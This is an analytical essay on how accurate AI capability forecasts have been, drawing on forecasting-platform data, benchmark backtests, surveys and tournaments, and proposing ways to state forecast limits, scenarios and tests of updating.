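In niplav's analysis of Metaculus and PredictionBook, how far ahead a forecast was made had almost no relationship with its accuracy. The correlation between time remaining and Brier score, where higher is worse, was 0.02 on Metaculus and −0.02 on PredictionBook, so forecasts made further ahead were slightly less accurate on Metaculus and slightly more accurate on PredictionBook. niplav also compared whole questions. Those that took longer to resolve got slightly better forecasts on PredictionBook, with a correlation of −0.05,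 but the relationship was indistinguishable from zero for the 557 Metaculus questions.

On both Metaculus and PredictionBook, niplav found the expected improvement in accuracy as the resolution date approached only when comparing forecasts on the same question. The Brier score improved by an average of about 0.003 a day on Metaculus and, for questions with at least ten forecasts, about 0.0025 a day on PredictionBook. These rates can't hold for long, since a year at 0.003 a day would change the score by more than its full range of 0 to 1.

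Long questions may simply be easier. Someone who asks about next month often picks an event that could go either way, while many questions about the next decade concern things that are unlikely to happen at all. Suppose a site has one question of each kind, with these Brier scores:

| Time left | Hard one-year question | Easy five-year question | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | – | 0.06 | 0.06 |
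| 1 year | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| 1 month | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.09 |

Forecasts on both questions become more accurate over time, but their average accuracy is highest with five years left. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, which niplav thinks probably explains the PredictionBook result.

niplav also tried to estimate when forecasts become about as bad as a coin toss. An S-shaped curve put this point at 3.6 years for Metaculus and 18 years for PredictionBook. An exponential curve put it at 75 days and less than one day. The S-shaped curve fitted the data only slightly better. Half of the forecasts on each site reached less than about four months ahead, and none on PredictionBook reached much beyond ten years, so the choice of curve largely determined the answer.

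Differences in question difficulty also make it hard to compare forecast accuracy between subjects. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* reports an analysis by the forecaster Vasco Grilo of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, 56 of them about AI. The site's forecasts beat Laplace's rule of succession by 1.25 points on all questions and by 0.88 on those about AI. AI may be harder to forecast, but as Alexander notes, Metaculus may also have asked harder questions about it.

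### Six methods tested on past models

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) backtested six ways of forecasting benchmark scores. Each method started from either a model's release date or the compute used to train it, then either forecast the score directly or first forecast one of two general measures of capability. One measure was the first principal component (PC-1), a single number that captures most of the variation across benchmarks. The other was the model's Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one.

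A two-step forecast fits a straight line and then an S-shaped curve:

$$z = cx + d, \qquad y = \sigma(ez + f).$$

Here $x$ is the release date or the logarithm of compute, $z$ is the capability measure and $y$ is the benchmark score. Pimpale and colleagues fitted the line only to models that set a record when they came out. They fitted the curve to all the models, assuming that a given capability leads to the same score whether or not the model set a record.

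They sorted 38 models by release date into four groups of about equal size. They fitted each method to the first group and forecast the second, then fitted it to the first two and forecast the third, and so on. The typical (root-mean-square) errors for record-setting models on six benchmarks, where a perfect score is 1, were:

| Capability measure | From compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
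| None | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Elo | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| PC-1 | 0.105 | 0.082 |

The best method was off by about eight percentage points. Few models set records, so the ranking of the methods is uncertain. Some test periods lasted only two months, and Pimpale and colleagues acknowledge they have little evidence about longer forecasts.

They then used the method based on release date and Elo to forecast January 2026, nearly a year ahead. PC-1 had done slightly better, but they didn't use it because it requires scores on several benchmarks, which many leading models lacked. They made one set of forecasts for a simple agent and another for the best publicly reported setup. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, their own agent solved about 33% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, while the best public one solved 62%.

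Epoch AI has published the best results at the end of 2025, which allow a comparison with the forecasts for the best setup:

| Benchmark | Forecast for January 2026 | Result at the end of 2025 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 87% | 80.9% | 6 points too high |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 66% | 82% | 16 points too low |

The typical size of these two errors is 12 points, compared with 9.5 for the same method in the backtest. Two results are too few to show that accuracy fell with the longer horizon. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low because they left out reasoning models, which use more computing power when answering. That could explain the error on Cybench, but not the one on SWE-bench Verified, where the forecast was too high.

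Pimpale and colleagues forecast a score of 0.73 in January 2026 on RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems on which a score of 1 matches a human expert. By the end of 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had set a record of 1.13. The two scores are not directly comparable. The forecast relied on data from METR, which had made little effort to get the best performance out of the models, so the forecast was for a weaker setup than the one that set the record. The record also covers only five of the seven problems.

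Pimpale and colleagues also forecast when a model would match the human experts on RE-Bench. Their central estimate was around December 2026, about a year too late. Their 95% interval, from August 2025 to May 2033, contained the actual date, but that is easy with an interval of nearly eight years.

### One-year forecasts

In a survey by the website AI Digest, 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI, most had some experience in AI, but few had more than five years of it. Half of them expected machines to beat people at every task by 2030, so they were more optimistic about the pace of progress than most surveyed researchers.

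The first five questions below are about benchmarks, including OSWorld, which tests simple computer tasks. The revenue question is about the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and the last is about the share of Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result | Skill against no change | 80% intervals containing the result |
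|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.94 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.23 | 87% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.57 | 70% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.74 | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.96 | 77% |
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 0.44 | 58% |
| Public concern | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | −6.9 | 73% |

The median forecast was more accurate than a forecast of no change on every benchmark, and much more accurate on four of them. On public concern it was far less accurate than a forecast of no change, because respondents expected worry about AI to spread quickly and the level of worry hardly changed.

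The 80% intervals for the five benchmarks contained the result 81% of the time on average. This is weaker evidence of good calibration than the number of intervals suggests, because all 684 share only five outcomes. If everyone had given the same interval for a question, the share for that question would have been either 0% or 100%. The OSWorld figure may also be out of date, since Epoch AI raised the result from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its analysis.

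The combined median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right because two errors partly cancelled. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and its reported score raised the record from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was roughly 30% too low before the announcement and roughly 10% too high afterwards. The 24% starting value was OpenAI's own measurement, whereas Epoch AI, whose tests decided the result, measured o3 at no more than 18.7%.

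Respondents who explained their Cybench forecasts often didn't extend the existing trend. Many thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny. Those who forecast SWE-bench Verified tended to expect scores close to 90%, because benchmarks often saturate quickly once scores begin to climb. However, when Epoch AI tested many models, 87% of the problems were solved by at least one model, so to score close to 90%, a single model would have had to solve nearly every problem that any of them could.

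The survey's medians were very close to the forecasts that Pimpale and colleagues made with a formula. The survey gave 88% for SWE-bench Verified and 62% for Cybench, and the formula gave 87% and 66%. Someone who saw the two sources agree in early 2025 would have had good reason to feel more confident in them, but both were too high on SWE-bench Verified and too low on Cybench.

The revenue forecast was the largest miss. The error came partly from the starting value, which was based on an OpenAI figure from August 2024. Epoch AI later estimated the three companies' total revenue at the end of that year at around $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $22 billion from that corrected starting point, but actual revenue grew about 4.8-fold. Even people who expected unusually fast technical progress underestimated how much customers would spend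 on AI.

Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its own models. The median forecast was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose, so the average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 that answering 50% every time would give. OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion, so that question was never resolved.

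Forecasts for 2026 again tended to be too low. METR's 80% task horizon had nearly reached the year-end forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey before the survey closed. Ajeya Cotra came third in the AI Digest survey, but her January forecast of the 50% task horizon looked too conservative by early March, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).

### Earlier contests and their surprises

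Forecasters did much worse in a contest that began in August 2021. Steinhardt's research group paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best scores on four benchmarks at the end of each June from 2022 to 2025 (*AI Forecasting One Year In*, 2022). The benchmarks included MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, the multiple-choice test of knowledge.

Forecasters expected scores of 12.7% on MATH and 57.1% on MMLU for June 2022. The actual scores were 50.3% and about 68%, both far into the tails of the forecast distributions. Progress was somewhat faster than forecast on a video benchmark and somewhat slower on a benchmark that tests whether image classifiers resist deliberate tampering.

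The MATH record jumped from about 7% to 50.3% on the day of the deadline, when Google published results for its Minerva model. If the deadline had been a day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. The accuracy of a forecast for a fixed date can depend on a single release, which is another reason to judge the whole distribution.

Hypermind's website limited how wide a distribution could be, so the software may have caused some of the overconfidence. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought a wider limit might have fixed his MMLU forecast but probably not his MATH forecast. Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from the group Samotsvety, which faced no such limit. Its forecast for 2026 gave only about a 25% chance of a MATH score above 50.3%, a level models reached in 2022.

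Forecasts for the next year were more accurate. In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023, and according to *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023), the results fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. Metaculus forecasts were about as accurate. Hypermind's forecast for MATH was good, but the MMLU result was again far outside its range. Steinhardt graded his own forecasts, and on only two questions, though he had published his reasoning in advance. He had identified most of the sources of improvement on MATH but forgotten that larger models would also train on more data.

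Forecasts with a longer horizon come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered questions in 2022. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to what happened:

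| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| AI performs at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

A result given a 2.3% chance should happen about one time in 43, so one such miss proves little. Four misses in the same direction are more worrying, but they are closely related. Better mathematical reasoning in language models contributed to at least two of them, and general improvements in those models affected all four.

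The same people were too optimistic about climate technology, so their mistake about AI was not simply pessimism about technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they did.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters beat neither a forecast of no change nor a simple extension of the trend. The group medians did much better than individuals, and there is weak evidence that they beat the no-change forecast, but they did not beat the trend. The Forecasting Research Institute says this is partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Even so, the result supports using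 the past trend as the baseline for AI, since experienced forecasters could not reliably improve on it.

### The 2016 expert survey

In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 352 machine learning researchers when AI would be able to do 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a high school essay. For each task, the respondents gave the dates by which it had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. A task counted as feasible if a leading laboratory could build a system to do it within a year.

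A grading in February 2023 used this definition to score forecasts about 5.5 years ahead. Ten of the tasks had been achieved, while the researchers' median answers implied about nine. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better. The score would have been worse if the researchers had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long (0.26) or two-thirds as long (0.29), so their overall sense of the pace was about right.

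The researchers were much worse at predicting which tasks would come first. Someone who gave every task a 28% chance, the overall share achieved (nine of 32), would also have scored 0.22. AI had achieved three of the seven tasks that the researchers gave a 50% to 89% chance, and six of the 20 that they gave a 10% to 49% chance. The grading rounded most probabilities down to 10%, 50% or 90%, which probably made the score 5 to 10% worse. Without that rounding, the researchers would have scored only slightly better than someone who gave every task the same chance.

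The result also depends on disputed judgments. Two changes made after readers objected, one about StarCraft and one about explaining moves in a game, raised the Brier score from 0.19 to 0.21. The grader also thought there wasn't enough evidence that AI could write a high school essay that earned high marks, while Alexander counted the task as achieved in 2023. Counting it raises the score to 0.24, and the scores for later and earlier dates are then both 0.29. This one judgment therefore changes the score more than half as much as moving all the dates later by a factor of 1.5.

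Alexander graded the same survey by whether each task arrived before or after its median date. Six arrived early and six late. Only one, beating the best players at the video game Angry Birds, fell outside the range between its 10% and 90% dates. He was impressed until he looked at the 2022 repeat, in which mostly new respondents answered the same questions.

By one count, AI achieved nine tasks earlier than the 2022 survey respondents expected and none later. They expected AI to be good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, but it had already reached that level in 2019. ChatGPT achieved five more tasks about three months after the survey, for which the median forecasts had been four to ten years. The expected order of the tasks had a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 with the actual order.

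Alexander suspects that respondents chose a number of years that sounded reasonable for a task of that difficulty, regardless of when they were asked. Someone who always answers "about six years" would be right in 2016 about a task that AI achieves in 2022, but wrong if asked again in 2022. The data partly fit this explanation, since the median forecast date moved three years later in the six years between the surveys. It would have moved six years if respondents had always given the same number of years, and not at all if they had kept to the same date. If he is right, the 2016 survey's good score depended heavily on when it took place.

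The score also leaves out the most distant forecasts. In 2016, the researchers' median forecast for when AI would match top competitors in the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, was 2051. That date looks decades too late, because AI reached gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, in 2025. The researchers' forecast that AI would not match top Putnam competitors by 2022 was counted as correct, but the 2051 date could not yet be counted as an error. The survey also asked for probabilities by 2026, so its ten-year forecasts can now be scored.

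Political forecasting has a longer record than AI forecasting. In a 2023 study, Philip Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that reached 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. The questions covered two slow-changing subjects, nuclear proliferation and national borders. Specialists did better than generalists on proliferation but not on borders, and accuracy fell faster with time on borders, so how quickly forecasts get worse depends on the subject, even within one field. We can't use the study to estimate how quickly AI forecasts get worse, because the main quantities in AI change every few months.

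### Whether the record shows a decay curve

Putting the results above in order of forecast horizon would not reliably show how much skill AI forecasts lose with each extra year, because each set has its own questions, forecasters and scoring method. Comparing the two expert surveys would even make forecasts look more accurate at longer horizons, since researchers in 2016 did better on tasks six years away than researchers in 2022 did on tasks three months away.

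Accuracy at the same horizon varies so much from year to year that a few years of data can't separate the effect of the horizon from luck in those years. About a year ahead, the forecast for MATH missed by 38 points in 2022, while the 2023 result landed near the middle of Steinhardt's distribution.

Another problem with benchmarks is that scores can't exceed 100%. A forecast of 95% for a date ten years away may turn out nearly right simply because the test is saturated by then. Errors on such a test grow while scores are climbing and shrink again near the top. Plotting these errors against forecast horizon would make very long forecasts look accurate, even though they wouldn't predict what models could do beyond the test.

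Forecasts of the same quantity probably get less accurate at longer horizons, as niplav found within individual questions and Farmer and Lafond found for industrial costs. But Farmer and Lafond could pool data on 53 technologies, many with decades of data. No comparable collection exists for AI, so a forecaster can't look up how much to widen a ten-year range and has to derive it from a model of the trend and its possible breaks.

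A forecaster cannot rely on a good one-year record to support her distant forecasts. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 and people who expected it later scored similarly on their benchmark forecasts. Those who expected it later did slightly better, but the difference could easily have been chance (p = 0.39). In the tournament, accuracy on short-term questions was almost uncorrelated with beliefs about long-term risks.

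To measure how accuracy declines as the horizon lengthens, the same forecasters would have to predict the same quantities one, two and five years ahead, and repeat this every year. The quantities could have no ceiling. Even then, ten years would give only two separate five-year periods. The next large set of results will come from the tournament's questions for 2030, about eight years after the forecasts. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

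## Stating the forecast and marking where it stops being informative

Nobody has measured how fast AI forecasts lose accuracy, so a reader can't tell from a probability alone whether any evidence supports it. The forecaster has to say whether any does, in words that still make sense when a journalist quotes only one line.

### What a single date leaves out

AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts* collects predictions from Metaculus and from the prediction market Manifold. In June 2026 it showed these probabilities for the arrival of AGI:

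| Before | 2028 | 2030 | 2031 | 2035 | 2040 | 2046 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 27% | 49% | 57% | 68% | 77% | 84% |

The median forecast is 2030, but the forecasters gave a 27% chance to the next eighteen months. Someone who saw only the median would think she had more than three years to prepare. The forecasters also gave a 16% chance to 2046 or later, and the table doesn't show how much of that 16% is the chance that the milestone is never reached.

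In the full list, the probability rises six points between "before 2035" and "before 2036", then only three more by "before 2040". Few people can have a reason to single out 2035, so the jump probably comes from different people answering separate questions. AI Digest warns that the forecasts "have limited precision" but doesn't say how limited.

A forecast that avoids these problems has seven parts:

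1. The milestone, with the version of the test and the rule that decides arrival.
2. Probabilities by several fixed dates, at least one of them within two years.
3. The 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the arrival date.
4. The probability that the milestone never arrives.
5. The conditions that the forecast assumes.
6. A baseline, with its own probabilities for the same dates.
7. Evidence of how accurate such forecasts have been at that forecast horizon, even if the answer is "none".

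The dates and the percentiles describe the same curve but serve different readers. Someone with a fixed deadline needs the probability by that date, and someone who can accept a 10% risk needs the 10th percentile. If the probability that the milestone is never reached is above 10%, there is no 90th percentile, and the forecaster should write "never" in its place.

### How likely, and how well supported

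A coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and a forecaster may also give AGI a 50% chance by 2030. The two numbers are equal, but she has far better evidence for the coin. The climate panel IPCC deals with this by using two scales, which Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, set out for its authors. The likelihood scale turns probabilities into fixed terms:

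| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The confidence scale runs from very low to very high. Authors choose a level by judging the evidence (limited, medium or robust) and how well its strands agree. Confidence is not a probability, so "low confidence" in a finding doesn't mean the finding is probably false. Authors also may not write "about as likely as not" when they don't know, so an AI forecaster who says 50% for lack of a better number would be breaking this rule.

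Mastrandrea and colleagues also match the form of a statement to the evidence. If scientists understand a process poorly, they give no number and explain what the outcome depends on. With better evidence they may give the direction of change, then an order of magnitude, then a range. They give a probability or a full distribution only when their confidence is high. By that standard, a forecaster might give a range for next year's ECI, but most published distributions for AGI would not be allowed. That seems too strict for AI, because nobody could then score the AGI forecasts and learn from them.

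The best argument for reporting both scales is that the evidence can change while the number stays the same. In 1990, 1995, 2001 and 2013, the IPCC gave the same range, 1.5 to 4.5 °C, for the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Research on the question grew a great deal over those years, but the range alone didn't show it. Weakly supported probabilities also tend to change more when new evidence arrives, which matters to anyone about to make an expensive commitment.

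One argument against adding a confidence label to a forecast is that the probability should already include the forecaster's doubts. If she distrusts the trend behind her forecast, she should widen her distribution instead of publishing a narrow one marked "low confidence". No scoring rule takes account of the label, so it can become an excuse for a bad forecast.

Using separate scales for probability and confidence can also confuse readers. The IPCC's 2013 report called warming above 6 °C very unlikely (at most a 10% chance), with medium confidence. It also called the range from 1.5 to 4.5 °C likely, with high confidence, which implies at most about a one-third chance of warming above 6 °C. The same outcome thus has two confidence levels. The statements are consistent if confidence applies to the probability rather than the outcome. On that reading, the evidence that the chance is below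 a third is stronger than the evidence that it is below 10%.

An AI forecaster can apply that reading without its vocabulary by publishing one probability for scoring, alongside the range that other defensible methods give. For an ECI of 200 by the end of 2030, the simple random walk gives 83%, and the same model using only data from March 2024 onward gives 99%. A version that allows for a stall, set out below, gives 71%. The forecaster could then publish "71%, with other methods as high as 99%", which is more informative than "71%, low confidence".

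### A rule for marking the limit

The following rule is a new proposal that combines the methods and results described so far. No forecasting organisation has adopted or tested it.

The forecaster marks a separate limit for the size of the gain, the date of arrival and the order of events. Each limit is the longest forecast horizon at which forecasts made in a similar way have beaten a named baseline. The record so far supports very little:

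| Claim | Baseline | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the gain by a fixed date | no change | about two years |
| Date of arrival | the date that the old trend implies | none shown |
| Order of two milestones | even odds | none shown clearly |

The two-year limit comes from just two overlapping forecasts in the ECI backtest. The closest evidence on dates is the 2022 tournament, where forecasters did not beat the trend, and the closest evidence on order is the 2016 survey, whose respondents could barely tell which tasks would come first. The order of milestones on a single scale is still predictable, since a record can't pass 200 before it passes 180.

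Beyond a certain horizon, the forecaster puts the baseline first. Once the old trend has probably broken, it is also a poor guide, so she gives scenarios without probabilities. At an illustrative rate of one break every five years on average, that point comes after about 3.5 years.

The forecaster still publishes her own probabilities for dates past the limit, labelled "for scoring only", because otherwise the field would never build a record of long-range forecasts. She should also say whether the limit is short because longer-range forecasts failed or because nobody has tested them.

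A drawback of the rule is that it can discount a correct forecast. Someone who correctly expected in 2022 that AI would reach gold-medal level in the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 had no track record, so the rule would have given the baseline more weight than her forecast.

### A complete forecast

This sample forecast uses the ECI data up to September 2026. It is a linear pool with weights set by judgment: 80% on the random walk with drift, corrected for autocorrelation; 10% on the same model with the pace doubled immediately; and 10% on a stall below 200.

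| Part | Statement |
|---|---|
| Milestone | Epoch AI publishes an ECI of 200 or more for a publicly released model. The first published value counts, on the September 2026 scale. |
| Percentiles | 10th: January 2028. 50th: mid-2029. 90th: never. |
| Probability of never | 11% |
| Conditions | Epoch AI or a named successor still publishes the index. The forecast assumes nothing about policy: the weight on a stall includes a deliberate slowdown. |
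| Baseline | The trend since March 2023 continues, without the correction or the extra cases. |
| Evidence | Size of the gain: better than no change up to two years ahead, in two overlapping backtests. Date: untested. Order: no claim. |
| Limits | Size of the gain: September 2028. Date: use the baseline until early 2030. After that, use the scenarios. |
| Scenarios for September 2031 | Progress stops now: 167. Half the past pace: 196. The same pace: 226. Double the pace: 285. |

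The probabilities by date are:

| By the end of | Forecast | Baseline | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 9% | 3% | baseline for planning |
| 2028 | 37% | 31% | baseline for planning |
| 2029 | 60% | 66% | baseline for planning |
| 2030 | 71% | 83% | for scoring only |
| 2032 | 81% | 94% | for scoring only |
| 2035 | 85% | 97% | for scoring only |

Up to 2029, the forecast stays within six points of the baseline. The later gap comes mostly from the weight the forecaster puts on a stall, which no record supports. If she moved half of that weight to the ordinary trend, the 90th percentile would go from "never" to 2036. The median would barely change, so reporting only the median would hide her most debatable choice.

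### Readers who hear "nothing will happen"

If a forecast gives no usable dates after 2030, a finance ministry may budget nothing for AI beyond that year. A company that opposes a new rule can cite the missing dates as a reason to wait, and a journalist can report that experts have no idea. Alarmed readers may make the opposite mistake and conclude that anything could happen next month.

Meteorologists can't say whether it will snow in Oslo on a given day next January, but people there still prepare for winter. Similarly, the baseline for AI implies large gains even when a forecaster can't say when they will come, since five more years of the old trend would add 59 points to the ECI. A forecaster can prevent much of the confusion about this by writing "we expect large gains but can't say in which year" instead of "not informative".

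METR's results page says, "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite." Because the warning gives a number and ties it to the current suite, readers can tell that it needs another look when the suite changes. But a hurried reader could mistake this limit on measurement for a sign that models can't do longer tasks. The warning also doesn't say how large the errors are. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, and more than half of it, counted in doublings, lies above 16 hours. The newsletter Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

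Better measurement wouldn't settle what a task horizon of months or years means in practice. In January, METR (2026) called it "fraught" to speculate about the effects of such horizons. Most human work of that length requires collaboration, which the task suite doesn't test, so a three-year task horizon wouldn't show that an AI could run a three-year project with a team.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives no probabilities for the overall path of AI to 2030. It presents four scenarios from the OECD and calls them all plausible:

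| Progress | AI in 2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Stalls | quickly does tasks that take people hours, but unreliably | airliner speeds after 1960 |
| Slows | a useful assistant for structured work on a computer | antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
| Continues | does many digital professional tasks that take people a month | Moore's law |
| Accelerates | matches or beats people at cognitive tasks | DNA sequencing, 2000 to 2020 |

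These descriptions are specific enough to compare with events, so they are much more useful than a statement that the future is uncertain. They also become outdated, so they need a date and regular revision, just as probabilities do. In the first scenario, progress halts after 2025, but the ECI record rose 17 points between September 2025 and September 2026. A stall could still begin, but it would start from a higher level.

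Readers may also infer probabilities from the number of scenarios of each kind. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the UK's Government Office for Science, has two scenarios in which progress slows, two in which it continues and one in which it takes off. The office deliberately left likelihoods out, so these counts should not be read as odds of 40, 40 and 20%. For the first edition, its staff combined the extremes of five uncertainties into 32 possible futures and removed the incoherent ones, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five most diverse and informative.

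In one of GO-Science's slow scenarios, many people still lose their jobs and security measures struggle to contain the harm, so a forecast of slower progress shouldn't be read as "nothing will happen". But GO-Science goes too far in saying that more data or calculated probabilities can't resolve this kind of uncertainty. Data has helped predict capability gains over a year or two, and a policy for next year should use it.

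### What the 2026 review recommends

In April 2026 the research organisation RAND published *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field. Language models wrote most of its text, and the human authors directed the work and checked the citations. It contains no new data, so its value is in its judgments of other people's forecasts.

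Sarma and colleagues want planners to use AGI forecasts to structure scenarios, not as dates to optimise around. They point out that defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. Sarma and colleagues rate the robustness of compute and investment trends as high, scaling laws as medium, and specific AGI dates as low. These ratings describe how consistent and independent a signal is, not how well it predicts dates.

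They also want forecasts that depend on choices, because an official can do little with a 20% chance of some event unless she knows how her decision would change it. They recommend tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away, roughly the range in which forecasts show any evidence of skill under the marking rule.

In their review, Sarma and colleagues recommend that planners spend less effort on precise probabilities in general, while the rule keeps these probabilities wherever a record supports them. They also consider the shift towards earlier AGI dates a highly robust signal, because surveys, markets and models all moved the same way. The rule gives no weight to a change of opinion until someone has scored it, and Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that forecasters share networks and incentives that can lead to correlated errors.

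It also says that whether AGI arrives in 2027 or 2030 matters little operationally. That is reasonable for a government that should build testing capacity either way, but not for an agency that needs two years to hire staff.

Forecasts can also change what happens, a problem raised in the review that the rule does not solve. Moore's law became partly self-fulfilling because chipmakers planned around it. An AI forecast that attracts enough investment could come true in the same way, and its good score would overstate how much the forecaster had foreseen.

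### Deciding past the limit

Past the limit, a decision-maker can compare plans across the scenarios. Suppose a government has three options, with these invented costs:

| Plan | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 5 | 30 | 80 | 65 |
| Build testing capacity now | 10 | 10 | 15 | 35 | 20 |
| Impose strict rules now | 40 | 30 | 20 | 15 | 40 |

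A plan's regret is how much more it costs than the cheapest plan for the same scenario. Building testing capacity is the cheapest plan in only one scenario, but its regret is never more than 20.

The government can also ask how likely a scenario would have to be to change the decision. If only a stall and an acceleration were possible, building capacity would have the lowest expected cost for any chance of acceleration between 18% and 60%. People whose estimates differ but fall within that range could still agree on the plan.

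They might then argue about the losses instead. If building capacity led to a loss of 60 under acceleration, strict rules would have the smaller maximum regret. Sarma and colleagues note that the harm from acting too early is easy to underestimate, because nobody can count the research that a premature rule prevented. They recommend investing in technical expertise, testing and monitoring, which are useful on any timeline, and they want planners to say openly when a policy makes sense only on a short timeline or only on a long one.

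Policies that depend on timing need triggers, which are observable events that prompt a new decision. Sarma and colleagues suggest two: AI completing multi-week software projects on its own, and AI automating more than half of AI research. They would base security measures on demonstrated capabilities and labour policy on observed effects such as job losses. Governments still have to prepare early, because legislation to expand unemployment insurance can take years.

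The review later warns against "trip wires" that set off a policy automatically. Thresholds are hard to define in advance, people dispute their meaning when the time comes, and policy changed little when AI passed earlier ones. But governments may have done little because they had never agreed what to do, which could equally support firmer commitments. One compromise is a trigger that requires named officials to meet and decide on a response within, say, 60 days, without fixing the decision in advance.

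A trigger also has to leave enough time to act. Suppose an agency needs a year to prepare for an ECI of 200 and accepts a 10% risk of being late. In the corrected trend model, the top of the 80% range one year ahead is about 23 points above the starting level, so the agency should set its trigger at 177, which the trend reaches around the middle of 2027. If the agency needs two years, the trigger falls to 158, which was about the record in March 2026, and it should already have started preparing.

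## Checking and revising a forecast before its date arrives

An agency that has to start preparing in 2027 for an ECI of 200 must judge its forecaster before any model reaches that score. She will revise her probabilities several times, and the agency can check whether those revisions have the measurable properties expected of someone who learns properly from evidence. She can also predict what should happen on the way to the milestone, and some of those predictions will resolve within months.

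### How much a probability should move

Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 30% chance of arriving within five years, but expects to say 40% six months from now. She should say 40% today, because whatever makes her expect the rise is evidence she already has. Her probability will still change, but the possible rises and falls, weighted by how likely they are, should cancel out.

Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, derive a test from this. They define movement as the sum of squared revisions, and uncertainty as $p(1-p)$. For a single revision from $p$ to $p'$, movement minus the uncertainty removed is

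$$(p'-p)^2 - \big[p(1-p) - p'(1-p')\big] = (2p-1)(p-p').$$

If revisions from $p$ average zero, the right-hand side also averages zero. Expected movement therefore equals the expected reduction in uncertainty, regardless of the kind or timing of the news. No uncertainty remains once the question resolves, so a forecast that starts at 30% should accumulate 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 of movement on average.

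Emma and Frank both start at 30%, and the milestone doesn't arrive:

| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emma | 30% | 70% | 20% | 70% | 20% | 0% | 0.95 |
| Frank | 30% | 25% | 19% | 13% | 7% | 0% | 0.02 |

Emma moved more than four times the expected amount, and Frank moved less than a tenth of the expected amount. But Frank may have done nothing wrong. His numbers are what a forecaster should report if the milestone, as long as it hasn't arrived, has the same chance of arriving each year (a constant hazard). In 70% of cases it doesn't arrive by the deadline, and his movement is 0.02. In the other 30% his forecast jumps to 100% when it arrives, and his movement averages 0.66. The average across all cases is 0.21.

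Emma's record looks worse, but it is also weak evidence. A coherent forecaster who starts at 30% has an average movement of 0.21. Because movement can't be negative, such a forecaster can have movement of 0.95 or more at most 22% of the time. Augenblick and Rabin give a tighter bound, which puts the 5% cutoff for a single path at about 2.5. They note that these bounds assume the worst case, and that no cutoff exists for too little movement on one path.

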